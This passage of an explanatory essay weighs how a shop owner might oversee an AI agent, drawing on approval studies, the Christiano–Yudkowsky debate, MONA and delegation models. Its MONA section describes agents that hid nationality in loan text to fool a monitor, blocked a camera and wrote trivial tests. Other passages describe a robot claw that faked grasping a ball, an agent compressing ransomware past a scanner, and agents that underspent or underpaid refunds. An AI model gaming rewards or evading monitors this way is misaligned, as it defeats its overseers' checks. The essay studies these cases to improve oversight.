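Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. Anthropic also reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. It does not show that auto mode caused the difference, since productive programmers may be quicker to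 adopt it, and pull requests are only a partial measure of useful output.

People did better in a study with far fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules in advance. The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving actions individually and 14.5 points less than automated review, so the people who reviewed each action blocked about six points more than the automated reviewer. The two studies used different reviewers and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that people review 18 prompts much better than several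 hundred.

### Fewer, larger approvals

Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of action prompts, which may be because people give more thought to larger decisions. They may also reject plans simply to improve them, while most individual actions give them no reason to object. Anthropic's experiment replaced commands with dangerous ones but did not do the same with plans, so nobody knows how many bad plans people would catch.

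Reducing the number of prompts is also not enough by itself. Even early in their sessions, when they had seen few prompts, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The information people see also matters. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fuller information cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review, perhaps because the changes gave them something concrete to check.

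Standing rules are the most extreme way to reduce approvals, since one decision covers a whole class of actions. Yan's participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to decide on those actions one at a time. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once setup was counted.

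On balance, the data support approving a plan and then a few consequential actions, with enough context to judge them, rather than approving everything. They do not show that approving only the plan is safe. An agent can depart from an approved plan, and even an agent that follows a plan to "match competitors' prices" can cut the teapot's price by 26%. To prevent that, the owner would need to limit the total price cut in the plan, for example to no more than 10% off any product this quarter.

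A classifier can take over routine approvals, but it catches only some of the problems a person would notice. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened in an agent's work. The most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands, which are the main target of Anthropic's classifier. If the shop's agent drops the product the owner is proud of, nothing is destroyed and no data leaves the shop, so a classifier of this kind is unlikely to block the change.

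The owner also learns from the actions she approves. If she has read the agent's letters to suppliers, she knows which suppliers are unhappy and can tell whether next quarter's plan makes sense. An owner who leaves every action to a classifier saves the time spent reviewing, but like Bainbridge's plant operators, she may know too little about the work to take over when it goes wrong. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which requires the knowledge an owner loses if she stops following the work.

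## Letting the AI predict its user's instructions

The shop owner could also save time by having the agent predict her answers and act on them, instead of asking her about each decision. Christiano defended this idea to Yudkowsky in 2015, in the comments on Arbital's article about task-directed AGI. They were discussing far more capable machines, but many of their arguments apply to any agent that guesses its user's wishes from her past decisions.

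### Why human decisions multiply

Christiano compared a genie, which gets its short-term objectives by asking people, with an "act-based agent", which predicts what people would say if asked. His first objection to the genie was that it would soon require an impractical amount of human work, because making one decision can require AI help, which in turn requires more human decisions.

Suppose a project raises five decisions that need a person, each of these raises five more, and so on for four levels. The total is 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 consultations, which take 52 hours at four minutes each. A fifth level would raise the total to 3,905 and the time to 260 hours, so answering twice as fast would not make up for even one more level.

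The growth depends on how many others each human decision leads to. If each leads to fewer than one more on average, because the agent can settle most details itself, the chain soon ends. That is probably usual in a small shop, but not in research where nobody knows the steps in advance.

### Acting on a predicted answer

Christiano's solution starts with any genie that behaves safely when people are involved. He modifies it to make what he calls a pseudo-genie. Whenever the original genie would consult a person or give her a chance to intervene, the pseudo-genie consults her only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts her response and behaves as if she had given it. If the probability is 1%, the 780 consultations fall to about eight, and the 52 hours to about half an hour.

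Christiano made two claims about the safety of this design. His weak claim is that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie also fails catastrophically. If every prediction is right, the pseudo-genie acts on the same answers as the original. He considered this obvious, but conceded that even the best predictor makes mistakes.

He made the strong claim that, when the person behaves sensibly, an inaccurate prediction can cause a catastrophe only if it looks obviously and badly wrong. He expected many smaller errors but thought they would be mostly harmless. A system that mispredicts its user does something she doesn't quite want for a while, but it doesn't start pursuing its own goals.

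Christiano gave the example of a pseudo-genie that predicts what he would instruct it to do. Barring exceptional circumstances, he did not expect it to predict an instruction that would foreseeably kill him, because it takes no subtle understanding of human values to know that he wants to live. He doubted that it takes a much subtler understanding to know that he wants to keep control of his machines. Similarly, the shop's agent might wrongly predict that the owner would accept cheaper packaging, but it would need only a crude picture of her to predict that she would not order it to empty her bank account.

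He set aside the problem that an AI might believe it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace its user, and so might predict instructions that no real user would give.

### What a predicted user leaves out

Christiano said the genie's only advantage seemed to be that it makes no errors when predicting people. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought this advantage was much larger than Christiano did.

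Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", but doubted that most of the genies people would want to build could predict reliably at the most critical moments. An overall accuracy figure can hide this weakness. An agent that predicts 775 of 780 answers correctly is 99.4% accurate, but one of its five errors may be about whether to sign a two-year lease. Such decisions are also rare, so the agent has few past examples to learn from.

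Yudkowsky objected to the strong claim because a prediction can look absurd to a person and still be reasonable given the data. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls, and the person is appalled. The owner may likewise agree to drop nine slow-selling products and be horrified when the agent drops the tenth, the one she is proud of. Yudkowsky thought people should stay involved because of this gap between what a person would find obvious and what a good modeller could infer.

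A person may also answer the hundredth question differently if the system simulated her first 99 answers, because she lacks the experience that would have shaped her reply. An owner who has approved nine price cuts for a teapot may remember some of them when the agent proposes a tenth. If the agent predicted her approval for the first nine, she sees one modest cut and agrees. Her reply then becomes evidence for future predictions, although she didn't know about the earlier cuts when she gave it.

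Another danger is that the system may select plans for their ability to win approval. Yudkowsky described a system that correctly predicts its user will approve a proposal, but the proposal kills the user. The system has searched through many proposals and found an extreme one that the user would approve by mistake. Suppose one plan in every 1,000 is ruinous but would still win the user's approval. If the system suggests a plan at random, it has a 0.1% chance of picking a ruinous one. If it searches 10,000 plans for the one the user would like best, about ten of them are ruinous, and the flaw the user overlooks may be what makes one of them look best.

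Christiano's weak claim allows for this case, because it makes an exception for any catastrophe that the original genie would also have caused. But Yudkowsky argued that nobody had yet specified an approval-based design in which a fatal outcome could not happen without a prediction error. He thought Christiano was assuming a solution to that problem.

### Objections that never appear

Yudkowsky's remaining concern was that many small, reasonable errors could add up to a large one. He imagined something important that a person would say in about one of every 100 rounds of commands. In any single round, the best prediction is that she will not say it.

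Suppose the owner has an independent 1% chance in each round of objecting that the shop is losing its character. An agent that always acts on her most likely answer predicts approval every time and is right in 99% of rounds. But the real owner has about a 63% chance of objecting at least once in 100 rounds (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Asking her in 1% of rounds would barely improve the agent's chance of catching an objection.

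| Rounds | Real owner objects at least once | Agent always predicts the likeliest answer | Same, but the agent asks her in 1% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 780 | 99.96% | 0% | 7.5% |

Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that a person who has kept quiet for 99 rounds might be very likely to speak up in the hundredth, in which case leaving out her objection would be a prediction error. He answered that a system with only partial knowledge of people could easily make that error. There might also be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated ones.

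Yudkowsky gave a related example in which a person checks a plan from ten angles, with a 40% chance of spotting a fatal flaw each time. She is more likely to miss the flaw than spot it at each check, so the predicted person misses it all ten times. If the checks were independent, a real person would have a 99.4% chance of catching it at least once. He thought this exact case was unlikely, because someone who misses a flaw once will probably miss it again for the same reason, and then the original genie would fail too.

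Christiano had suggested a partial remedy earlier in the exchange. He thought a classifier could learn to flag any instruction that a person had a 1% chance of objecting to vigorously, and that this would catch most of the instructions she would in fact object to. He warned that the classifier might fail if something optimised plans to get past it, which he said should never happen. In the shop example, though, the classifier would flag all 100 rounds, and if the agent asked the owner about each one, she would be back to answering every question.

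The agent could instead draw each predicted answer at random according to its probability. The objection would then appear at least once in 63% of 100-round runs, as it would with the real owner, and the agent could consult her when it did. This would take little of her time, but only if the agent had correctly estimated the 1% chance of an objection.

### Where they agreed and where they still differed

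Christiano argued that if an AI works well with human involvement, developers could make a version that works with very little, provided it predicts people well enough. Yudkowsky eventually accepted most of this argument, on the condition that "well enough" meant the predictions were actually accurate, not merely reasonable given earlier data. If a genie could already predict its orders reliably in every kind of case, he thought converting it would take much less work than building it had. But he suggested that predicting orders this reliably might require examining a programmer's brain at the molecular level.

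Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how well the AI systems people ought to build could predict human behaviour. They also disagreed about why a person's answers matter. Christiano argued that a strictly superhuman AI would have no reason to involve people, who are needed only for abilities that early systems lack, such as reasoning about other people. Yudkowsky replied that people also provide direction, because some questions, such as what to value or whether to give in to blackmail, have more than one self-consistent answer, and an AI that excels at well-specified problems may still settle on one that people would reject.

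Yudkowsky also suspected that Christiano did not share his sense of how dangerous small faults could be. He compared the first smarter-than-human AI to a space shuttle that explodes because one seal is at the wrong temperature. Christiano agreed that they differed about the overall risk, but attributed most of their practical disagreements to different approaches to research.

A comment in a related Arbital thread presents Christiano's proposal to turn nearly all the safety problems of a task-based AI into learning problems. If the user says "paint all the cars pink", the AI treats this as evidence about which individual steps she would approve of. She would reject a plan with huge side effects, so the AI learns to avoid such plans. The comment argues that experiments can show which parts are hard to learn, and that handwritten rules have a poor record compared with learning.

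Yudkowsky replied that the experiments might come too late. A simple system could appear to have learned a concept perfectly because its test problems were just like its training problems, which would leave the critical assumption untested. He did not object to pursuing both approaches in parallel.

The pseudo-genie's occasional consultations test its predictions, but only weakly. If all eight real answers match what the system predicted, its true error rate could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the owner would have to confirm about 300 predictions in a row, which is 38% of the original 780 consultations. Most randomly chosen questions are also routine, so they would provide little evidence of accuracy at critical moments.

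### How well models predict one person

Researchers have begun to measure how accurately models predict an individual's decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions about whether an agent may share a particular piece of a user's data. The researchers asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant in scenarios about health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. Their system predicted each person's choices from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people.

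The system's predictions were 85.1% accurate overall. They were 66.9% accurate without any record of the user's own decisions, and a history of just one to four requests improved this by 10.8%. Counting only its high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but left other decisions unpredicted.

At 85.1% accuracy, an agent would get about 116 of the 780 decisions wrong. If errors were independent, it would predict four decisions in a row correctly, one at each level, about 52% of the time. Permission decisions are probably easier to predict than many business decisions, because participants were consistent and often agreed with one another. Participants often allowed too much or too little, so a correct prediction can reproduce a user's mistake.

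Studies of "digital twins" are less encouraging. A digital twin is a language model given information about a person and asked to answer questions as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins with rich personal data predicted individual answers with an average accuracy of 0.748. This was only modestly better than a model given no information about the person, and not significantly better than one given only demographic details. The twins' answers also varied less than people's.

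*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with personality questionnaires. A model can have a low average error by giving answers close to the population average, and in many of the setups tested, models did roughly this. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

More data about a person may not be enough to predict their answers. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses a dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered 500 questions, plus 88 more whose answers a model has to predict. It argues that this breadth of data does not by itself produce a faithful digital twin, because existing methods do not specify how a given fact about a person should change a given prediction. The paper proposes learning explicit rules for this and tests them on questions about product prices.

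These results matter to the shop owner because the errors tend towards the average. A predictor with this bias will predict her ordinary preferences well but miss unusual ones, such as her pride in one slow-selling product. If its answers vary too little, rare objections are also less likely to appear. For now, the evidence supports Yudkowsky's doubts about accuracy.

It does not refute Christiano's strong claim, which was about much more powerful systems. A wrong guess on a personality questionnaire is also the sort of harmless error he expected. And an agent that had watched the owner run her shop for a year would have more relevant evidence than a survey provides.

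### Approval as a substitute for results

Christiano had described a closely related design in 2014, the approval-directed agent, which chooses each action by how highly its user would rate it rather than by how well it would achieve a goal. He calls both these agents and systems that imitate people "act-based", but acknowledged in the exchange with Yudkowsky that approval might raise additional concerns. An approval-directed agent can look for the action its user would rate highest, including one she would rate too highly, whereas an imitator just does what she would probably do.

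Arbital's *Automated assistants* describes an imitative assistant that predicts how its user would carry out a command and does the same. To answer "Which direction is home?", it has to learn to combine a compass reading with a location. "Arrange a trip to Boston" requires much more, and the demands on the predictor grow with the range of commands. The user may also give a command that she could not carry out herself, such as finding the most efficient way to learn chemistry.

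Christiano intended such systems to keep learning about their users. In his account of narrow value learning on Arbital, the AI can gather more data and ask more questions as its relationship with them changes. Experience with reward models suggests that this continued learning matters.

A reward model learns to predict how people would rate an AI's behaviour. Developers use it because training an agent to play a difficult game can take billions of steps, far more than people could rate. People rate a sample, the reward model predicts their ratings of the rest, and the agent learns from the predictions. In early experiments, this let agents learn a lot from a small amount of human feedback. But when people stopped providing new ratings, the agents eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward models scored highly.

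Training an agent with a reward model can lead to a problem like the one Yudkowsky worries about, where plans win approval by mistake. The reward model is most reliable for behaviour similar to what people have rated, but training moves the agent towards anything that scores well, including unfamiliar behaviour that the model scores too highly. People can correct these mistakes by rating the agent's current behaviour. A pseudo-genie could be corrected in the same way by consulting its user, but only if it does so often enough in situations that are new to it.

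Real human ratings do not remove the problem entirely. In another experiment, a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the ball.

### Training on approval of each step

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a way to reduce such exploitation in training. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), was meant to prevent an AI from learning plans in which one step sets up a later deception.

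In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected future rewards.

MONA replaces this with

*rᴵ*(*s*, *a*) + *rᴬ*(*s*, *a*),

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

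Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. They compare the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same feedback for both.

| Task | With ordinary training | With MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then code that passes them | Wrote correct but trivial tests, then poor code | Wrote better tests and better code |
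| Remove nationality from a loan application, then decide on it | Hid clues to nationality in the rewritten text | Decided without using nationality |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and scored with two blocks | Pushed in one block |

In the loan task, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The agent trained in the ordinary way learned to describe an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. It never mentioned nationality, so a monitor found nothing to penalise. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

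The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a second, fixed model make the decision and rated the rewritten application by that model's success. The agent learned to convey nationality to it through the tone of the text. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance, which is also what the owner judges when she approves a plan.

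MONA only partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. The agent still has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is, and the method does nothing to prevent deception that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, an agent could hard-code the expected answers. The experiments were also small. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps each, and the third was a simple grid. AI models supplied the step-by-step ratings in the first two, so the study does not show how much human time the method would take.

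Farquhar et al. intend MONA for cases where monitoring may fail. They do not recommend it for current systems, for which they consider better monitoring sufficient. In their example, developers train an agent to make a profit, and it discovers that it can send emails containing ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers then use the scanner's results in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the agent has no incentive to learn this, because compressing the code would not look useful to the overseer.

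However, the agent will also not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Developers also have to make each step small enough to judge accurately, and the smaller the steps, the more of them a person or program has to rate.

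## How much discretion to grant

The owner must first decide which choices the agent may make alone, whether she answers its questions, approves its plans or rates single steps. Since the 1970s, economists have studied a similar decision, in which a boss can leave a choice to a better-informed subordinate but knows that the subordinate wants something slightly different. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the standard model to Bengt Holmström, who proved in 1977 that, under simple assumptions, the boss does best to allow every option within one range and forbid the rest.

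### A cap on the advertising budget

Suppose the shop spends between $0 and $1,000 a week on advertising. The right amount, *t*, changes from week to week and is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. In thousands of dollars, *t* is uniform on 0 to 1. The agent can work out *t* from the sales data, but the owner would have to study the data herself. If the shop spends *a*, her loss is (*a* − *t*)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. Because she told the agent to raise sales, it aims too high, at *t* + *b*. Let *b* be 0.2, or $200 a week.

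She could fix one amount for every week. The best choice is the middle of the range, $500, and her average loss is then

∫₀¹ (½ − *t*)² d*t* = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

With full discretion, the agent overspends by exactly *b* every week, so she loses *b*² = 0.040.

She could also let the agent choose freely up to a cap, *k*. The agent runs into the cap when *t* + *b* is above *k*, so when *t* is between *k* − *b* and 1. The shop spends *k* in those weeks, so she wants *k* to equal the average *t* across them, which is the midpoint, (*k* − *b* + 1)/2. Solving for *k* gives *k* = 1 − *b*, so the best cap here is $800.

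To find her loss with this cap, divide the weeks into two groups. In a share 1 − 2*b* of them the cap doesn't matter, and she loses *b*² as before. In the remaining 2*b*, the right amount lies anywhere from *b* below the cap to *b* above it, and the average squared distance over such a stretch is *b*²/3. Her average loss is therefore

(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³,

which is 0.029 when *b* is 0.2. The formula holds for *b* up to 1/2.

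| Bias *b* | Fixed amount | Full discretion | Best cap | Loss with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | $900 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | $800 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | $700 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | $600 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | $500 | 0.083 |

Giving the agent full discretion works better than setting a fixed amount until the bias reaches about 0.29. Capping the agent's spending works better than either until the bias reaches 0.5, when the cap has fallen to $500 and the agent always spends exactly that.

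The owner's remaining option is to study the data herself each week and name the exact amount. She then loses nothing from bias, but the work counts as a loss of *c*. This is worth doing only if *c* is below 0.029, her loss with the capped agent. Suppose a miss of the full $1,000 is as bad for her as 600 minutes of work. Her weekly loss is then equivalent to 50 minutes of work with the fixed amount, 24 with full discretion and 17.6 with the capped agent. She should study the data herself if it takes ten minutes, but leave it to the capped agent if it takes half an hour. With an agent whose bias is only 0.1, doing it herself is worthwhile only if it takes less than about five minutes.

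Later work tested how far the result extends. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied cases in which the boss cannot use payments to influence the informed party, just as an owner cannot with software. According to Ball and Gao, they found that a single range remains best if the bias varies little with the circumstances, but that the boss should offer only two fixed options if it varies a lot. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed for a broader class of problems that a single range is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

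The boss must also keep to the limits she has set. In an earlier paper, *Relational delegation* (2007), Alonso and Matouschek considered a boss who may go back on her word, and still found that a simple threshold is best when biases are small. The owner can reduce the risk of going back on her own limits by having the shop's software enforce the cap.

The standard model also assumes that the agent already knows *t*. Ball and Gao consider an agent that has to make an effort to find out. Some discretion then has a second benefit, because an agent with no choice to make has no reason to investigate. When the bias is small, the best rule sets a cap and also forbids the option an uninformed agent would pick, along with those close to it. In the advertising example, an uninformed agent would spend $700. If the owner forbids $700 and amounts close to it, the agent has to look at the data to decide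 whether to go higher or lower. It is uncertain whether AI agents shirk in this way, but the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped their best ideas after small experiments and left more than half of their budgets unspent.

### Errors that the owner cannot predict

The owner in this model knows that her agent overspends by $200 every week, but she does not know when a misreading will happen, in which direction it will go or how large it will be.

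Not knowing whether the agent aims $200 too high or $200 too low does little harm, because she can set a floor of $200 as well as the cap of $800. An agent that aims high never aims below $200, so the floor does not affect it, and the cap does not affect an agent that aims low. Her average loss is 0.029 in both cases.

Not knowing the size of the agent's error matters much more. Suppose an agent has no bias, but in one week out of 100 it misreads its budget and spends $5,000. The average squared distance in that week is about 20.3, so her average loss under full discretion is 0.203 a week, more than twice the loss from the fixed amount. A cap of $1,000 cuts this to 0.003. The cap never restricts the agent in an ordinary week, because the right amount is never above $1,000. She should therefore set some limits according to the worst mistake the agent could make, even if its usual mistakes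 are small.

Averages are also misleading when a loss is permanent. Under the formula, enough good weeks can offset one terrible week, but if that week closes the shop, there are no later weeks to make up the loss.

### An agent that may want the opposite

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, drop the assumption that the user knows what the agent is aiming at. Their AI wants either exactly what the user wants or exactly the reverse. She cannot tell which and assigns no probability to either. She judges each arrangement by

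η × worst case + (1 − η) × best case,

where η is the weight she gives to the worst case. She can limit how many people the AI acts on, and how much its data reveal about each of them.

Their numerical example concerns medical treatment, but it works equally well for discount vouchers. Suppose the shop has 90 customers. A voucher earns the owner $1 if she sends it to any of 40 of them and loses her $1 if she sends it to any of the other 50. She doesn't know which customers are in which group. Let η be 5/8.

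| What she allows | Vouchers | Best case | Worst case | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vouchers | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full data, the AI picks the number | Up to the AI | $40 | −$50 | −$16.25 |
| Full data, fixed number | 40 | $40 | −$40 | −$10 |
| Restricted data, fixed number | 15 | $15 | −$5 | $2.50 |

In the last row, she has limited the data so that at least a third of the customers in any group the AI can pick out are worth a voucher. A hostile AI that sends 15 vouchers can therefore waste at most ten. A friendly AI may still be able to use the data to find 15 customers who are certain to respond.

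Fudenberg and Liang prove that this lopsided restriction is the best kind. If the user would otherwise do nothing, as here, she should let the AI learn who would clearly benefit but limit what it can learn about who would clearly be harmed. If she would otherwise act on everyone, she should do the reverse. They also show that with unrestricted data, each extra dollar gained in the best case means a dollar more lost in the worst, whatever number she fixes. A limit on quantity therefore reduces how much she can lose, but only restricting the data improves the tradeoff between the best and worst cases.

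Another result is that a user who becomes more cautious should first take back the decisions she can already make well without the AI. In one example, a treatment helps 44% of one age group, 70% of a second and 10% of a third. She should take back the 10% group first, then the 70% group, and the 44% group last. She already does well in the 10% group by treating nobody, but when a treatment helps about half the patients, her own default does little better than a coin toss, so an informed AI has more to add.

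The worst case is harsher than a misreading, because an agent that misunderstands its user does not try to pick the most harmful options. The model therefore fits deliberate disregard better than honest error. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that an AI could be partly aligned, and that a user who delegates repeatedly would learn about this from the outcomes, but the user in their model decides only once. She also has to know how much her data reveal, which is hard for a shop owner. She could, however, withhold customers' names and past complaints from an agent that only needs to choose who gets a voucher.

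### When imperfect alignment is good enough

People often hand decisions to someone whose interests differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when it is rational to do this with an AI. Their answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the user's, and what options are open to it, which they call its "reach".

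They distinguish universal delegation, in which the user would accept the agent's choice in any decision, from delegation in a particular context. Universal delegation requires almost perfect agreement. If the user learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would have to adopt its ranking of every pair of options. Delegation in a context requires only that she expects to do better by delegating, given the decisions likely to come up there.

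In one of their examples, a box is worth −5, 3 or 8 to Alice, with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two values that the box does not contain, but opening it is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, and she does not know which. If he shared her payoffs exactly, letting him decide would give her 2.33 on average. With his actual payoffs it gives her 1.92, so she should decide herself. But a difference in values does harm only when it changes a decision. If his payoffs differed from hers by only half a point in either direction, he would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned Bob, and letting him decide would still give her 2.33.

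In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can choose among three boxes and he can choose among five. Her boxes are worth 0.67 on average and his are worth 1.90, so she would gain from delegating to him even if he charged a fee of 1. Delegating to an agent with greater reach can also make her worse off if the agent gets into bad situations that she would never have encountered. For example, an agent that contacts 200 suppliers in a day will find better offers than its owner could, but it will also encounter more swindlers.

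Herrmann and colleagues assume that the agent has consistent beliefs and preferences, though they concede that AI systems often don't. Their method for scoring an agent covers only choices between accepting and rejecting. The user also has to know roughly which decisions will come up, which is easy for price changes on 40 products but very hard for "raise profit". That goal is close to universal delegation because the owner cannot list in advance what the agent will have to decide.

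### Taking control back

The owner can also change her mind partway through. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), Yan, Roze and colleagues model a project that passes back and forth between an autonomous AI and a person working with AI help. The person makes the work more reliable but costs more, each handover adds to the cost, and errors tend to cluster. For example, an agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the result then misleads it further.

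They represent clustering with a Hawkes process, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of later ones. In a simple version with invented numbers, the error rate per hour at time *t* is

0.1 + the sum of 0.4 × 2^−(*t* − *s*) over all earlier errors,

where *s* is the time, in hours, of each earlier error. Just after a single error the rate is 0.5, five times the usual level, and three hours later it has fallen to 0.15. Each error leads directly to about 0.58 others, and these lead to more, so one initial error becomes a cluster of about 2.4 on average. If checking halves the effect of each error on later ones, the average cluster shrinks to 1.4. An hour of checking is therefore worth more straight after a mistake than during a quiet week.

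To see whether real agents behave this way, Yan and colleagues examined 163 recorded sessions of coding agents and 950 benchmark runs. In both sets, models that included earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that left them out. The evidence from the coding sessions is limited because the test portion contained only 52 errors and the labels were provisional.

They then trained a policy for switching control between a person and an AI in a simulated project, where higher scores are better. When the AI began in control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When a person began, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the person in control throughout. A policy trained without a detailed memory of when errors had occurred scored −97.2 when a person began, so switching control at the wrong times was worse than never switching.

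The amount of human work in the best policy depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI began in control, people were in charge 0.9% of the time if errors had half the standard effect on later errors, 46.4% at the standard effect, and 73.6% at one and a half times the standard effect. Raising the cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard value cut the human share from 76.0% to 13.7%. An owner who does not know how strongly her agent's errors affect later ones cannot derive a precise schedule from this model.

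It also assumes that she sees every error immediately and that checking weakens the chain, but she might not notice a misreading of her goal for weeks. In the model, control changes hands at random moments, at a rate the policy sets, so the model does not cover emergency stops either. Its general advice is still easy to follow. If the agent sends two wrong orders in one morning, she should check its work closely for the rest of the day, then less closely as the hours pass without another error. If she needs half an hour to catch up after each handover, she should switch less often.

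### Four features of a job

The owner can't tell from these models which of the shop's jobs to hand over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists 11 characteristics of a task. The four most relevant to discretion are how easily someone can check the result, whether the effects are reversible, how much damage a failure would do, and how much context the agent needs. The paper links the last to privacy, because an agent that needs more context sees more sensitive information. An agent is also more likely to misread a job that depends on context the owner has never written down.

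The paper recommends standing permissions for routine work with low stakes and reversible effects. When the stakes are high, the agent should get access only when it needs it, only for that task and, where appropriate, only after a person agrees. If nobody can readily check a job's result, the paper recommends dividing the job into parts that someone can check. It exempts short, predictable and unimportant tasks from these precautions, which would take more effort than the tasks are worth.

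| Job | Checking | Reversing | Stakes | Background needed | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing descriptions | Minutes | Easy, with saved copies | Low | Little | Publishes alone, and she reads a sample |
| Changing prices | Quick for the price, slow for its effects | Mostly easy | Medium | Some | Acts alone within a band |
| Paying refunds | Minutes | Hard, but each one is small | Low singly, higher in total | Some | May pay small claims but not refuse any |
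| Signing supplier contracts | Hard | Hard | High | A lot | Researches and drafts, and she signs |

The owner can lock the safety warnings and measurements in the descriptions and leave the rest of the text to the agent.

She can let the agent change prices as long as each product stays within 10% of its price at the start of the quarter. Measuring from a fixed starting point prevents ten small cuts from adding up to a large one. If the agent sets a wrong price within that range, she can correct it in a minute, though customers who have already bought will expect to keep the price they paid.

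Refunds need a different kind of limit. In the standard model the agent tends to do too much, so the owner sets a cap. But an agent that pursues profit is likely to pay too little, as Claude Opus 5 did in simulation, and a cap on refunds would not prevent that. The owner can instead let the agent pay any claim up to $50 and require it to send her every claim it would refuse. Because customers have also talked agents into giving money away, she should add a weekly total of, say, $300.

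A supplier contract has all the features that call for little discretion. The owner may not know for a year whether the contract is a good one, the shop cannot easily get out of it, and the right choice depends on things like whether she trusts the supplier's manager. The agent can still do most of the work by finding suppliers, comparing terms and preparing a draft. It could also place trial orders of up to $200 on its own, since a bad one costs little and gives her some evidence about the supplier.

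An agent that pursues profit may find ways around limits on single actions. It could send every customer a 30% voucher without changing a listed price, or place a $200 trial order with the same supplier every day. The owner therefore has to limit totals and effects as well as single actions, and she will not think of every loophole.

With invented but plausible figures, this arrangement takes her 260 minutes for the quarter, before any repairs: 60 to set up, 30 to read a sample of descriptions, 40 to decide ten prices outside the band, 40 to review 20 refused refunds and 90 to read two contracts. In the earlier comparison, thirty bounded tasks took 300 minutes, and the open profit goal took 240 at a 30% chance of misreading. The new arrangement so takes at least 20 minutes longer than the open goal and saves at most 40 minutes compared with the bounded tasks. Its main advantage is that the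 agent can take many small steps towards higher profit, while the actions that risk the most expensive mistakes still need her signature.

### Widening discretion with experience

These limits suit an agent that the owner has just started using. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes graduated authority. A new agent would have mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while one with a good reputation would work with little intervention. If the agent's reputation drops suddenly or it behaves suspiciously, the system should withdraw its permissions at once.

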